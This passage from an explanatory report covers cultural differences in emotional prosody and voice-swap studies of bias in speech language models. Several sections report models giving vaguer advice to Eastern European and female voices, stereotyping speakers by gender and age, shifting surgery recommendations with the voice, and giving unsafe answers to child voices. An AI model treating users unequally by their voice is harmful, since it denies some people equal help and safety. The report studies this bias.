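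The own-group advantage varies with the emotion. An older meta-analysis, summarized in *Second Language Ability and Emotional Prosody Perception*, found that anger and sadness were the easiest emotions to recognize in foreign voices, while happiness had the largest own-group advantage. One proposed explanation is that happy sounds help hold a group together, so outsiders have less need to understand them. A voice system that recognizes anger in foreign voices may therefore still fail to recognize happiness in them.

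A wordless sound that conveys sympathy in one culture may not convey it in another. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reports results from a 2016 study in which listeners in ten countries matched vocal bursts to stories. Listeners matched sadness correctly at least 85 percent of the time in every country. They matched sympathy correctly 83 percent of the time in the United States, 45 percent in Poland and 34 percent in South Korea, where they did no better than chance.

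### Display rules and the restrained voice

People also adjust how they express emotion to follow display rules, the social norms about when and how strongly to show a feeling. These rules can lead them to exaggerate a feeling, tone it down or hide it. Most research on display rules concerns the face, but Kamiloğlu, Manokara and colleagues (2024) studied them for the voice in *When to Laugh, When to Cry*. They asked 280 people in each of four countries how appropriate their community would find ten sounds in different settings.

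Laughter, sighs and crying were among the most acceptable sounds in the United States, the Netherlands, Türkiye and China, while moans and roars were among the least. People in all four countries considered the sounds more appropriate in private than in public, and more appropriate with close friends and family than with others. But the size of these differences varied. The private-public difference was 0.33 standard deviations in the United States and 0.60 in China. The difference between close and more distant company was largest in the Netherlands, at 0.68.

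The participants reported their community's norms, but people may behave differently. It's also unclear which norm applies to a voice assistant. The older man may be alone at home, where crying is more acceptable, but he may see the machine as a stranger or suspect that a company is listening.

A restrained voice is easy to mistake for a calm one. In two hypothetical communities, half of all callers to a helpline are distressed, and 80 of every 100 calm callers speak in a flat voice. In the first community, 20 of every 100 distressed callers also sound flat. In the second, where norms favor restraint, 60 do. So 20 percent of flat-voiced callers are distressed in the first community, compared with 43 percent in the second. A system trained on the first community to treat flat voices as calm would miss three times as many distressed callers in the second, and adding more recordings from the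 first would not correct this.

Human listeners may partly allow for speakers' restraint in expressing emotion. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, had Canadian and Chinese participants rate both the strength of a vocal expression and the strength of the feeling behind it. Both groups judged the feeling to be at least as strong as the expression. A system trained only on ratings of how emotional a voice sounds would not learn this adjustment.

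### What machines learn from one group's labels

When raters from different cultures disagree about a recording, the usual majority vote discards the smaller group's view. Suppose seven of ten raters come from a culture in which a certain tone sounds calm, and three from one in which it sounds sad. Then every recording with that tone gets the label "calm". A larger dataset with the same mix of raters would repeat the error in more recordings.

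Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* that such disagreements partly reflect social and cultural diversity, and that developers should model them. They want developers to replace fixed categories with continuous scores, such as valence and arousal. But an average score can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give a recording 2 out of 7 for valence and half give it 6, the average is a neutral 4, which nobody chose. To avoid this, developers would have to keep the whole spread of ratings, which the paper also discusses.

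Larsen and colleagues' experiment gives a less direct reason to distrust emotion labels. They ran separate text, audio and face models on the same acted recordings. All three models agreed on only 4.18 percent of the recordings, and each gave a different answer on 54 percent. The team takes this as a sign that perceived emotion depends heavily on the channel. But the models did not use exactly the same emotion labels, and inaccurate models would disagree even when a speaker's words, voice and face all expressed the same emotion.

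A model can preserve differences in how people hear emotion by predicting each rater's answers separately. *More Similar than Dissimilar* describes a model with a separate output for each of 1,998 podcast raters. When a new person rates a few recordings, the system finds the known rater whose output best fits those ratings and uses that output to predict the person's later ratings. On three other datasets, this predicted people's ratings better than picking a known rater at random or averaging all 1,998. A company could try the same approach with listeners in a new country, but it has not been tested that way and would work only if some of the original raters hear voices in much the same way as the new listeners.

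Translation can make raters' labels differ even when they hear the same thing. Gendron and colleagues counted "frustrated" as a correct answer for anger, and a stricter rule would have lowered the scores. A developer makes a similar choice for thousands of recordings when translating "anger" as either a word that covers only rage or one that also includes mild annoyance. Sauter and colleagues used stories partly to avoid relying on exact translations of emotion words. Number scales reduce the problem, though people in different countries may use the same scale differently.

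### Moving a model from English to Mandarin

*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* measured how well emotion recognition transfers to another language. The team trained WavLM on 104 hours of English podcasts and tested it on Taiwanese Mandarin. They then trained it further on 1 to 20 hours of Mandarin and compared the results with those of models trained only on Mandarin.

After training on 2 hours of Mandarin, the English model detected arousal (how agitated a speaker is) as well as a model trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin alone. It needed 20 hours to do the same for valence (whether the speaker feels good or bad). With only 1 or 2 hours of Mandarin available, starting from the English model was better for both measures than starting without it. English data is therefore useful to a company with few recordings in a new language, but more so for detecting arousal than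 valence.

Matching the Mandarin model on valence also required little accuracy. Its valence predictions had a correlation of 0.365 with the human ratings, accounting for about 13 percent of the variation in those ratings. For arousal, the correlation was 0.606, or about 37 percent of the variation. A system with this accuracy on valence would often be wrong about whether a Mandarin speaker was pleased or upset, even though it had been trained on Mandarin speakers.

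The Himba listeners did better on valence than on arousal, the opposite of the models. The most likely reason is that the listeners heard exaggerated laughs and growls, while the models processed ordinary speech, in which much of the valence may lie in the words. The researchers suspect that WavLM's mostly English pre-training also made valence harder to recognize in Mandarin, but they did not test this.

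### Telling the causes apart

When a system misreads people from another culture, there are at least three possible causes. They may express the feeling differently, the raters may have labeled the same sound differently, or the model may have had too few examples. The causes can occur together, but each calls for a different remedy and leaves different evidence:

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Likely remedy |
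|---|---|---|
| Different expression | People in the same emotional state sound measurably different in the two cultures | Recordings of local speakers, or asking users how they feel |
| Different labeling | Two groups of raters give the same recordings different labels | Labels from local raters, with each person's rating kept |
| Too little data | Errors keep falling as developers add local recordings with the same kind of labels | More local recordings |

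To detect differences in labeling, researchers can have raters from both cultures judge speakers from both cultures. If Taiwanese raters score both groups of speakers lower than American raters do, the difference lies in the raters or in how they use the scale. If each group of raters is more accurate with speakers from its own culture, this own-group advantage suggests that the cultures also differ in how they express emotion.

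In *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures*, Liang, van Hout and van Heuven (2026) had Dutch and Korean listeners rate the strength of each emotion voiced by Dutch and Korean actors. *When Speech Becomes Emotional*, a Leiden dissertation, extended this design to four groups of listeners. Most earlier studies had used only one group of listeners or one language, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the speakers or the listeners.

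Differences in expression are harder to establish because researchers need to know what speakers feel without relying on how others judge their voices. They could ask the speakers, or record them in situations with a known emotional effect, and then compare pitch, loudness and pace. *Vocal communication across cultures* reports that almost no studies have closely compared how cultures produce vocal emotion. Most of the evidence comes from listeners' judgments, often of actors, who may not show the restraint that display rules require.

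A shortage of data is the easiest cause to test. In the Mandarin study, a few hours of local recordings were enough for a model to recognise arousal, so a lack of data explains much of the original gap. For valence, a model trained on English and 20 hours of Mandarin did no better than one trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin alone, and both did poorly. More recordings of the same kind may therefore improve valence recognition only slowly.

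The study can't show whether the remaining valence errors come from expression or labeling, because the speakers, the language and the raters all changed together. Pang and colleagues found gender gaps that vary by language, and these are similarly hard to explain. For the Mandarin recordings, researchers could next have American and Taiwanese raters judge the same clips from both collections. This would require new ratings, since the Mandarin dataset includes only combined scores, not each rater's answers.

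## How answers change when only the speaker's voice changes

Women and men may get different answers from a voice system because they ask about different things, phrase their questions differently or call from places with different noise levels. To find out whether the voice itself matters, researchers use a voice-swap test, in which they change only the voice and compare the answers. For example, the test might show that when the speaker says "I got the results back today", the system comforts a young woman, asks an older man a brisk question and changes the subject with a child.

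### Why the test isolates the voice

Each question acts as its own control. Some questions are hard and produce poor answers for every speaker, but that difficulty cancels out when researchers subtract the scores of two answers to the same words:

Voice effect = average over all questions of (score with voice A − score with voice B)

The recordings can come from people reading a shared script, or from a speech generator that can say any sentence in a voice cloned from a short sample. Human readers sound natural, but they differ in pace, emphasis and microphone. Cloning removes most of that variation, but a generator may imitate some accents less accurately than others, and the model being tested may react to the flaws.

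A speech language model can also give two different answers to the same recording. One pair of answers therefore proves little, and researchers need to ask many questions or use a setting that removes the randomness. But asking more questions can't make up for testing too few voices. If one Polish woman's voice gets worse answers than one British woman's across a thousand questions, the result holds for those two voices and may have nothing to do with being Polish.

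A cascaded system passes a voice-swap test automatically if it transcribes every speaker correctly, so nearly all the experiments concern speech language models.

### Equal politeness, unequal help

In March 2026, *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues) tested whether such models give equally useful advice to everyone. The study used 40 questions about everyday situations, such as negotiating a raise, asking about a rental or reporting a safety problem, plus a second version of each with hesitations. The researchers used voice cloning to record all 80 in 12 voices, one male and one female for each of six accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and Southern British. Three open models (LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni) answered every recording, producing 2,880 replies. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated the text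 of each reply from 1 to 5 without any information about the speaker.

Replies to the Eastern European female voice had the lowest average helpfulness score, 3.15, and replies to the Southern British female voice had the highest, 3.62. Replies to the Eastern European male voice scored 0.38 points higher than replies to the female one, a wider gender gap than for any other accent. For the US and British accents, replies to the female voice scored slightly higher than replies to the male one.

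The models were about equally polite to everyone. The judge found no difference in respectfulness in 88 percent of comparisons between replies to the same question asked in different accents. The unhelpful replies were mostly vague and usually lacked specific steps the user could take. Replies with a helpfulness score of 1 or 2 had a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for those with a 4 or 5. The Eastern European female voice received these low-scoring replies 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the Southern British female voice. A user would have trouble noticing this, because the replies are polite and the user has no better ones to compare them with.

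The statistical evidence for an accent effect depends on who does the scoring. In the judge model's 2,880 ratings, the differences among the six accents were well within chance (p = .33). In the paired comparisons, replies to Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192 times, with the rest tied (p = .007). This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence because the team tested the accent that had already come last of the six, and the same replies appear in several comparisons.

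Human raters found clearer differences. Eighteen people repeatedly picked the most and least helpful of four replies, a method called best-worst scaling, without knowing which accent had prompted which reply. If they had preferred the replies equally, each accent would have scored 0.167. Replies to Eastern European voices scored 0.114 and replies to Chinese voices 0.126, both significantly below the 0.202 for US voices. Replies to Indian English voices scored highest, at 0.249, and those to Southern British voices came fourth. The raters and the judge model agreed fairly well on which accent fared worst, but native speakers did not always get higher-rated replies than everyone else.

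The cause is also uncertain. Each combination of accent and gender had only one voice, so "Eastern European female" refers to a single cloned speaker. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that something else about her voice, or about the cloning, could have produced the result. The models labelled 95 percent of recordings "US English" and identified the accent correctly 19 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. A deliberate stereotype about Eastern Europeans therefore seems an unlikely explanation, although an accent can affect a reply even when the model can't name it.

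Mishearing is a more plausible explanation for at least one model, LFM2-Audio. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed all six accents about equally well, but LFM2-Audio's word error rate was 15 percent for the British voices and 57 percent for the Eastern European ones, partly because it sometimes answered the questions instead of transcribing them. It also had the widest gap in helpfulness between accents, 0.59 points, with British voices again at the top and Eastern European voices at the bottom. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest model, had a gap of 0.14 points and produced only 4 of the 879 low-scoring replies.

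### A second look at the same voices

In April, the same group scored replies to the 40 questions without a judge model (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026, *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*). They counted the words in each reply and measured how closely its meaning matched the question, with 1 as a perfect match. LFM2-Audio's replies to the Eastern European female voice were on average 18 words shorter than those to the male voice but closer to the topic (0.77 against 0.65). Its replies to the US female voice were 11 words longer than those to the US male voice. Neither measure captures helpfulness directly, since a short reply that stays on topic could be concise or could lack details the user needed.

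The April study also tested how people experience such replies. Twenty-four participants spoke questions aloud and heard them again in a converted voice with another accent or gender, while 19 others only listened to recorded conversations. The researchers had picked the replies in advance and assigned them at random, so the participant's voice did not affect them, but participants still perceived bias. One wrote that the AI "was more gentle because I had a more feminine voice", and another thought that it took male voices more seriously. A user's impression of equal or unequal treatment is therefore poor evidence about the system, and researchers need to compare the replies themselves.

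The participants' comments also complicate the finding of equal politeness. In one reply, the system asked a speaker who had already used English to repeat the question in English. Several participants called this rude or insulting. A judge model that rates each reply for courtesy could miss the insult, because the request is offensive only to someone who knows what the speaker said and how clearly.

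### Stereotypes that the voice sets off

In most other voice-swap tests, a model describes or advises the speaker, and researchers check its answers for stereotypes. In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) studied eight models available in November 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o Audio, Qwen2-Audio, Voxtral, Llama-Omni and two versions of MERaLiON. They assembled 1,370 real and synthetic recordings, matching each male speaker with a female speaker of similar age and accent who said the same words. The models chose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", and "logical" or "emotional".

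Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest bias. Its log odds ratio was 0.63 for occupations and 0.34 for adjectives, where 0 means no link between the voice and the stereotype. The occupation figure means the odds of choosing the stereotypically male occupation were 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. If the model identified 50 of 100 female speakers as lawyers rather than legal assistants, it would identify about 65 of 100 male speakers who said the same things as lawyers. Llama-Omni, Voxtral and the newer MERaLiON had no significant bias.

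Gemini also wrote short profiles of speakers in pairs, with a man's and a woman's recordings supplied together. It used "analytical" and "authoritative" far more often for the men, and "collaborative" and "engaging" far more often for the women. This pairing may have led it to contrast the two speakers, which an ordinary conversation would not encourage.

To compare voice with text, Holtermann and colleagues gave the models the same words in writing, along with a typically male or female name. Gemini's log odds ratio for occupations was only 0.23 with names, and nearly all the models showed stronger bias with voices than with names. This may be because a name is a weaker reminder of gender than twelve seconds of speech, but voice users give that reminder with every sentence and can't easily leave it out.

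The models that recognized a speaker's gender most reliably also stereotyped speakers most strongly, while Llama-Omni and Voxtral, which were no better than chance at recognizing gender, showed almost no stereotyping. The comparison covers only seven models, because GPT-4o Audio declined to name anyone's gender, and the more biased models were also larger and generally more capable. In a separate experiment, altering the pitch of the recordings changed how strongly the models stereotyped the speakers, which is stronger evidence that the voice plays a role. Developers could in principle use pitch changes to reduce the bias, though an empathetic system would then lose some emotional cues.

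### Open-ended answers to many speakers

Forcing a model to choose between "logical" and "emotional" may create a bias that would never appear in ordinary use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, therefore let 12 models write freely. The models suggested hobbies for a speaker, wrote a story for them, assessed them as a job candidate, cast them in a show and profiled them as a customer in a luxury shop. The recordings were of real people reading shared scripts, including the CREMA-D actors.

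The team scored each model by how much its answers for one group differed from its answers for another. For two groups, the score comes to:

Score = 100 × ½ × sum over all answers of |share for women − share for men|

Suppose a model suggests cooking to 60 percent of women and hiking to 40 percent, but cooking to 20 percent of men and hiking to 80 percent. The shares differ by 40 percentage points for each hobby, so the score is 40. A model that made the same suggestions to both groups at the same rates would score 0, and one that never suggested the same hobby to a man and a woman would score 100.

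The 12 models averaged 14 on hobbies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 20, and DeSTA2.5-Audio scored highest, at 46. DeSTA2.5-Audio tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. Its stories more often featured nurses, waitresses and librarians when the speaker's voice was female, and mechanics and jazz musicians when it was male. Lin and colleagues checked whether a few unusual voices had caused these differences by reassigning the speakers to random groups 10,000 times and recalculating the scores. The gender difference was larger than chance would explain in 53 of the 60 combinations of model and task.

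The accent experiment used recordings of 406 people reading the same English paragraph. They had six first languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Mandarin. Only 19 of the 60 combinations were statistically significant. Some of the non-significant combinations had scores as high as 16, because small groups of speakers differ a lot by chance. A second set of recordings, in which 24 speakers each read 400 sentences, produced a similar ranking of the models. The experiment compared second-language speakers only with one another, so it cannot show whether people with foreign accents get worse answers than native speakers.

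The hiring task had the lowest average scores, about 2 for both gender and accent. Lin and colleagues caution against reading this as fairness, because most models gave nearly every candidate the same assessment of middling competence and average pay. A model that ignores the speaker will pass a voice-swap test, and so would a sympathetic voice assistant that answered every user with "I'm so sorry, that must be hard".

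Models can still discriminate when they grade people. In November, Schlosser (2026) reported in *Accent bias* on a University of Washington study of interviews and tests. All the speakers read the same script, but Google's and OpenAI's models scored speakers from China and Nigeria lower than Americans and Britons. Unlike *VIBE*, this study compared American and British speakers with others, which may be why it found a clear difference in a similar setting.

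Gender bias was weaker in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), which tested nine models on spoken multiple-choice questions. The speaker's gender had relatively little effect on the answers, while the language and the order of the options had a large effect. A multiple-choice question with a correct answer leaves less room for assumptions about the speaker than a request to suggest hobbies does. The effect of a voice therefore depends heavily on the task, and an empathetic conversation is more like an open-ended task than an exam.

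### Surgery recommendations for 36 voices

Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, tested six models on a higher-stakes decision, whether a patient needs surgery. They converted 170 written patient cases into speech using 36 voice profiles. Twelve came from speakers who were either in their twenties or at least 60, and 24 came from four young speakers, each in six styles, such as happy, sad and whispering. The models were DeSTA2.5-Audio, GPT-4o mini audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni.

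The experiment compared speech with text and one voice with another. The table gives the largest difference for any model, in percentage points, both when it answered directly and when it had to reason about the diagnosis first.

| Comparison | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Text and speech | 34.9 (DeSTA2.5-Audio) | 11.5 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Young and old voices | 11.8 (Qwen2.5-Omni-3B) | 7.6 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
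| Male and female voices | 9.8 (DeSTA2.5-Audio) | 2.0 (DeSTA2.5-Audio) |
| Styles of expression | 7.8 (DeSTA2.5-Audio) | Not reported |

Switching from text to speech had the largest effect, but the direction varied by model. DeSTA2.5-Audio recommended surgery in 54 percent of cases from text and 89 percent from speech, while GPT-4o mini audio went from 27 percent to 5 percent. Bias against particular speakers can't explain most of this, because Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 98 percent of cases from the original text but 15 percent from automatic transcripts of the speech, which removed the voice and had few errors. A model that changes its recommendations this much after small changes in wording is unreliable for all speakers.

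Comparing age groups gives better evidence about the speaker's effect on the answers. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery for 85 percent of the young voices and 74 percent of the old ones. Four of the six models showed a significant difference between age groups when they answered directly, and five did when they reasoned first. Most recommended surgery less often for older voices, though DeSTA2.5-Audio did the opposite when answering directly. The synthetic old voices were slower and slightly harder to transcribe, with a word error rate of 8.9 percent versus 6.1 percent for the young ones, so part of the gap may come from intelligibility rather than assumptions about age.

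Tam and Chen chose only speakers whose age and gender were obvious to human listeners. When they checked 200 random profiles, the voice suggested the wrong age in 18 percent of cases and the wrong gender in 5 percent. Even if a patient's age should influence a decision about surgery, the patient's record would be a better source than a model's guess from the voice, which will often be wrong.

Gender had a smaller effect. Half the models showed a significant gender difference when they answered directly, but none did when they reasoned first. DeSTA2.5-Audio had the largest gap, which Tam and Chen report as 8.0 points in one place and 9.8 in another, with more recommendations for men in both cases.

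Tone of voice made little difference to most models, but most of them also failed to recognize it. Five of the six identified the style of expression correctly no more than 17 percent of the time, about the rate for guessing among six options. A model that recognizes more from a voice can be swayed by it in more ways. DeSTA2.5-Audio identified the style correctly 41 percent of the time, and it recommended surgery for 93 percent of the sad voices and 85 percent of the happy ones.

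### Breathy and creaky voices

Swapping one speaker for another changes pitch, accent, pace and much else at once. To study a single feature, researchers can keep the same speaker and alter how the vocal folds vibrate. A breathy voice lets extra air through and often sounds intimate. A creaky voice, or vocal fry, is low and rattling. Listeners may take it for authority or boredom, and they tend to judge it harshly in young women.

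In *Lost in Phonation*, Lameris, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025) made versions of the same spoken requests in an ordinary voice, a breathy voice, a creaky voice and a voice that turned creaky toward the end. They gave these versions to LFM2-Audio and OpenAI's voice service, and a judge model rated the replies. OpenAI's system labeled almost every speaker male and did not respond differently to the voice types, so the findings concern only LFM2-Audio.

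In mock job interviews, breathy and creaky voices led to lower salary offers and weaker support for leadership roles than ordinary voices. Female voices also led to worse outcomes than male voices on both measures. In the therapy task, the advice to breathy and creaky speakers emphasized action more. The team reports the direction and significance of these effects but not their size. It also considered the model reliable at recognizing gender, whereas the March study found it no better than chance, so even basic results for this small model may depend on the prompt and the recordings.

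The team also ran the recordings through a speech emotion recognition model. The model labeled breathy voices calm or neutral more often and fearful less often. It also labeled women's voices fearful or surprised more often. A frightened person with a naturally breathy voice could therefore get an answer meant for someone calm.

In a related experiment, *Speak Your Mind*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025) had models continue a speaker's sentence in the speaker's own voice. The wording of the continuations was much the same for breathy, creaky and ordinary voices. It differed with the speaker's gender in only one model, VAE-GSLM, which was also the only one that could reproduce different speakers' voices convincingly. The other models may have been unbiased only because they retained so little of the voice.

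### Child voices and unsafe requests

Answering every voice the same way is a problem for some requests. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, October 2026) tests assistants for smart glasses. The assistants receive a short video from the wearer's point of view along with a spoken request. All the requests are harmful, such as asking to share one's location publicly, which is riskier for a child than for an adult.

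The team had five synthetic voices, including children and adults of both genders, each speak the same tenth of its 2,902 requests to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The model gave unsafe answers to between 68.3 and 72.1 percent of the requests, depending on the voice. Compared with adult voices of the same gender, the rate was 0.2 percentage points higher for the girl's voice and 2.8 points lower for the boy's. Both differences could be due to chance. When the request could harm the speaker, the model gave unsafe answers to both child voices 80.6 percent of the time, at least as often as to the adult voices.

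The result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a newer Qwen model seldom adapted its answers to a child's voice. But the result covers only one model, and the experiment did not establish whether that model failed to recognize the children or recognized them and took no extra care. With about 290 requests per voice, the experiment could also have missed a difference of a few points.

### How little of this measures empathy

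Most of these experiments measure helpfulness, stereotypes, safety or medical decisions, and only one of the voice-swap tests included a rating close to empathy. In the therapy task, Lameris and colleagues had their judge rate "emotional validation", or how far a reply accepts the user's feelings. Neither voice quality nor gender had a significant effect on this rating, although both affected others. The paper's conclusion lists empathy among the things that voice quality changed, but the emotional validation rating does not support that. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't prove that the model validated everyone equally, since a single judge's five-point score could miss subtle differences.

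*EchoMind* (2025), a benchmark for empathetic speech models, comes closer to measuring how a reply sounds, because its Vocal Empathy Score rates the model's voice. The score hardly changed with the pitch of the user's voice, and the user's gender had minimal effect on overall performance. But the team grouped existing recordings by pitch and gender, so the comparison is less controlled than a test that presents the same sentences in different voices.

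The most direct evidence that gender affects simulated empathy comes from a study of text rather than voice. In *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024), GPT-4o read short stories by students about good and bad experiences and rated its empathy for each from 1 to 5. According to UC Santa Cruz's *AI chatbots perpetuate biases when performing empathy, study finds*, the model rated its empathy higher when the prompt described the person as female, while its ratings for a male person were closer to those of human readers. Adding gender to the prompt widened the average gap between the model's ratings and people's from 0.34 to 0.40 standard deviations. Higher ratings may not mean that the model would write kinder replies.

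Results about helpfulness show that a speaker's voice can change the content of an answer in at least some models. The same mechanism could change how much comfort a speaker receives, but these results can't show who would receive more. If the UC Santa Cruz finding carried over to speech, a model that gives a woman vaguer advice might also give her more sympathy than it gives a man.

When a person needs something done, sympathy includes being helpful. If the older man's results are bad and he wants to know whom to call, a gentle reply with no useful information fails him. But a grieving person may want a short reply with no advice, which a judge would mark down as vague. In such conversations, a lower helpfulness score could mean either worse or better treatment.

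## Adapting to age and gender versus stereotyping

A voice-swap test can show that an answer changed with the speaker's voice, but people still have to decide whether the change was good. For example, a man and a woman each ask a voice assistant, in the same words, for help picking workout clothes. It suggests tank tops and shorts to him, and sports bras and leggings to her. Some researchers would call this personalization, or fitting an answer to the individual user. Others would call it stereotyping, because the assistant drew conclusions about a person from the group their voice suggested.

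### A scoring guide that rewards adaptation

The gym example comes from *ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark and training method from ByteDance and National Taiwan University that treats the two answers as a success. A judge model uses the benchmark's scoring guide to rate replies from 1 to 5. A reply can earn 5 points for using trendy slang with a young user, or for suggesting swimwear that suits the user's gender. Slang gets only 2 points if the user is elderly. A condescending tone or recommending a men's product to a woman gets 1 point.

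The way the team chose questions reflects the same view. A language model answered each question once for each of two contrasting voices, and the team kept only the questions whose answers differed significantly. This removes questions to which the voice is irrelevant, such as who the US president is. But this filter can't distinguish a real difference in clothing needs from a stereotype in the model's answers.

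Yang and colleagues then trained an open model, Kimi-Audio, on example replies and on rewards based on the guide. Its score on the gender questions rose from 3.09 to 4.24. Ten people who had not read the guide also rated its replies to these questions as more natural after training, at 4.38 on average compared with 3.12 before. But they were judging replies to other people's requests, and a woman whom the assistant took for a man might have rated them differently.

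### How BASIS-Bench tests for stereotyping

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a model should adapt to a speaker's age or gender only when the user explicitly asks it to. The swimwear suggestion that receives the top score in ParaS2S would count against the model under this rule. The paper's benchmark, BASIS-Bench, applies the rule to eight open speech language models: Audio Flamingo 3, Audio Flamingo Next, DeSTA2.5, MOSS-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Step-Audio2 and Voxtral.

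BASIS-Bench evaluates models on three axes. The robustness axis measures whether a model understands different groups equally well and can recognize a speaker's age and gender. The stereotyping axis measures whether it relies on stereotypes without being asked to adapt. The personalization axis measures whether it can adapt when the prompt tells it to.

On the stereotyping axis, a synthetic voice says a sentence or two and the model chooses a suitable continuation. In an invented example, an older man says, "I bought a new phone today." The stereotyped continuation is that his grandson has to set it up for him, and the anti-stereotyped one is that he had it working before lunch. A third option has nothing to do with phones. The team reviewed an existing collection by hand and removed flawed items, such as those that mixed age and gender stereotypes. This left 67 items on age, which compare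 older men with younger men, and 242 on gender.

The models rarely choose the irrelevant option, so the main question is how they divide their choices between the other two. The benchmark summarizes this with the idealized context association test (ICAT) score, which here works out to:

ICAT = 2 × the smaller of (% stereotyped choices, % anti-stereotyped choices)

A model that splits its choices evenly scores 100, and one that always picks the stereotype scores 0. An 80-20 split scores 40 whichever way the model leans, so the score measures the size of the imbalance, and readers need the percentages to see its direction. As in a voice-swap test, a model can also score well by ignoring the speaker.

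### Separating the voice from the language model

A stereotyped choice can have several sources. The audio encoder may represent some speakers less accurately than others (the acoustic effect). The language-model backbone may have learned stereotypes from text (the backbone effect). Or the sound may change how the backbone behaves (the interaction effect). To separate them, Ambilduke and colleagues run each item in four conditions. The model receives either speech or a transcript, and the prompt either states the speaker's age or gender or leaves it out. For elderly speakers, Qwen3-Omni chose the stereotyped continuation this often:

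| Input | Age not stated | Age stated |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 48.9% | 79.7% |
| Speech | 53.1% | 85.3% |

The transcript row involves no sound, so its rise of 30.8 points comes from what the backbone associates with the word "elderly". Sound adds 4.2 points over the transcript when the prompt leaves out the age and 5.6 when the prompt includes it. In the speech row, stating the age adds 32.2 points and lowers ICAT from 92.3 to 29.4.

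That last rise could mean that the model had not recognized the speaker's age, or had recognized it but not used it. To find out which, the team also asked each model to classify the speakers. Qwen3-Omni correctly identified 88.1 percent of the elderly speakers, so it usually recognized their age but made little use of it.

Across the eight models, stating the age of an elderly speaker raised stereotyped choices by 20.1 percentage points, from about 50 to 70 percent. For young speakers, the increase was 9.2 points. Stating gender had a smaller effect, 4.7 points for women and 3.4 for men. An elderly voice without a label raised stereotyped choices by an average of 4 points compared with the transcript. This last increase appeared in seven of the eight models, but there were so few items that a shift of that size in any one model could be due to chance.

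The effect may be smaller than 20.1 points in ordinary conversation. A prompt that mentions the speaker's age and then asks for an appropriate continuation implies that age matters, and a person given the same instructions might also adjust their reply to the speaker's age. But a company that passes a customer's profile to its voice assistant gives the model the same kind of label.

The results also show that a model can look fair because it fails to use the speaker's age. Voxtral chose stereotypes for elderly speakers 48.8 percent of the time, which is almost perfectly balanced, but it recognized only 13.4 percent of them as elderly. When the prompt stated their age, it chose stereotypes 75.7 percent of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 recognized none of them as elderly, yet it stayed fairly balanced at 54.2 percent even when the prompt stated their age. Training that improves a model's use of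 vocal cues, as ParaBridge's does, could therefore make a balanced model biased, so developers would need to repeat the stereotyping test afterward.

### Adapting on request

On the personalization axis, the prompt tells the model to adapt to the speaker, and most models adapt badly. In the gender test, they choose between two answers to a spoken question, such as a men's and a women's version of the same watch. From speech alone, the eight models on average picked the right version for 76 percent of female speakers but only 39 percent of male speakers. Given only the transcript, they chose the women's version about 70 percent of the time, so much of their apparent success with women came from a default preference for that version. When the prompt stated the speaker's gender, they were right for 99 percent of women and 94 percent of men.

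The age test is harder to interpret. It counts friendly, funny answers as correct for children and formal, expert answers as correct for adults, and its instructions to the judge model describe the adult style as "cold and impersonal". Qwen3-Omni gave adult-style answers to 73.5 percent of the adults' questions when given transcripts and 26.3 percent when given their speech. Ambilduke and colleagues suspect that training on speech favors a conversational style. The test would classify a warm, plain answer to a grieving man as suited to a child, so a low adult score is weak evidence that a model talks down to adults.

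Models that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalize less, and stating the speaker's gender increased both stereotyping and personalization. Better recognition of gender therefore won't solve the problem alone, because a model also has to learn when to use that information.

An assistant can stereotype a user even when she asks for a personal recommendation, for example by suggesting cooking and yoga because she is a woman when she asks for hobbies that would suit her. The team avoided such cases by limiting its gender test to products with explicit men's and women's versions and to health questions that depend on biological sex. It also warns that perceived gender is not the same as biological sex, which makes a voice a poor basis for medical advice.

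### When nobody asks

The request-only rule protects people whose voices give a misleading impression and spares everyone else uninvited guesses. It drew on *Stereotype or Personalization?* by Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), who found that text chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. When users asked, the chatbots obscured how identity had influenced their answers. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose this influence. A voice assistant could say that it suggested women's sizes because the voice sounded female, and the user could then correct it. Such a disclosure would work in a shop but would sound odd to someone who is crying.

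The rule works badly for children, who seldom ask for answers suited to their age. In a ParaS2S example, a child asks how to buy stocks, and the model reply explains that a parent or guardian may need to open the account. Few people would object to that, and the safety tests with child voices also assume that a model should adapt to a child without being asked. BASIS-Bench itself makes an exception for children. It removed stereotyping items about them, such as one in which a child enjoys a playground, partly because they reflected "legitimate personalization", although nobody in those items had asked for personalization.

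Mistaking a child for an adult is also worse than the reverse, because the child may come to harm, while an adult taken for a child may feel insulted. This justifies some caution when the evidence of age is uncertain, especially if the precaution is mild. An adult with a high voice loses a few seconds if the assistant mentions a guardian, but a refusal could deny them help they are entitled to.

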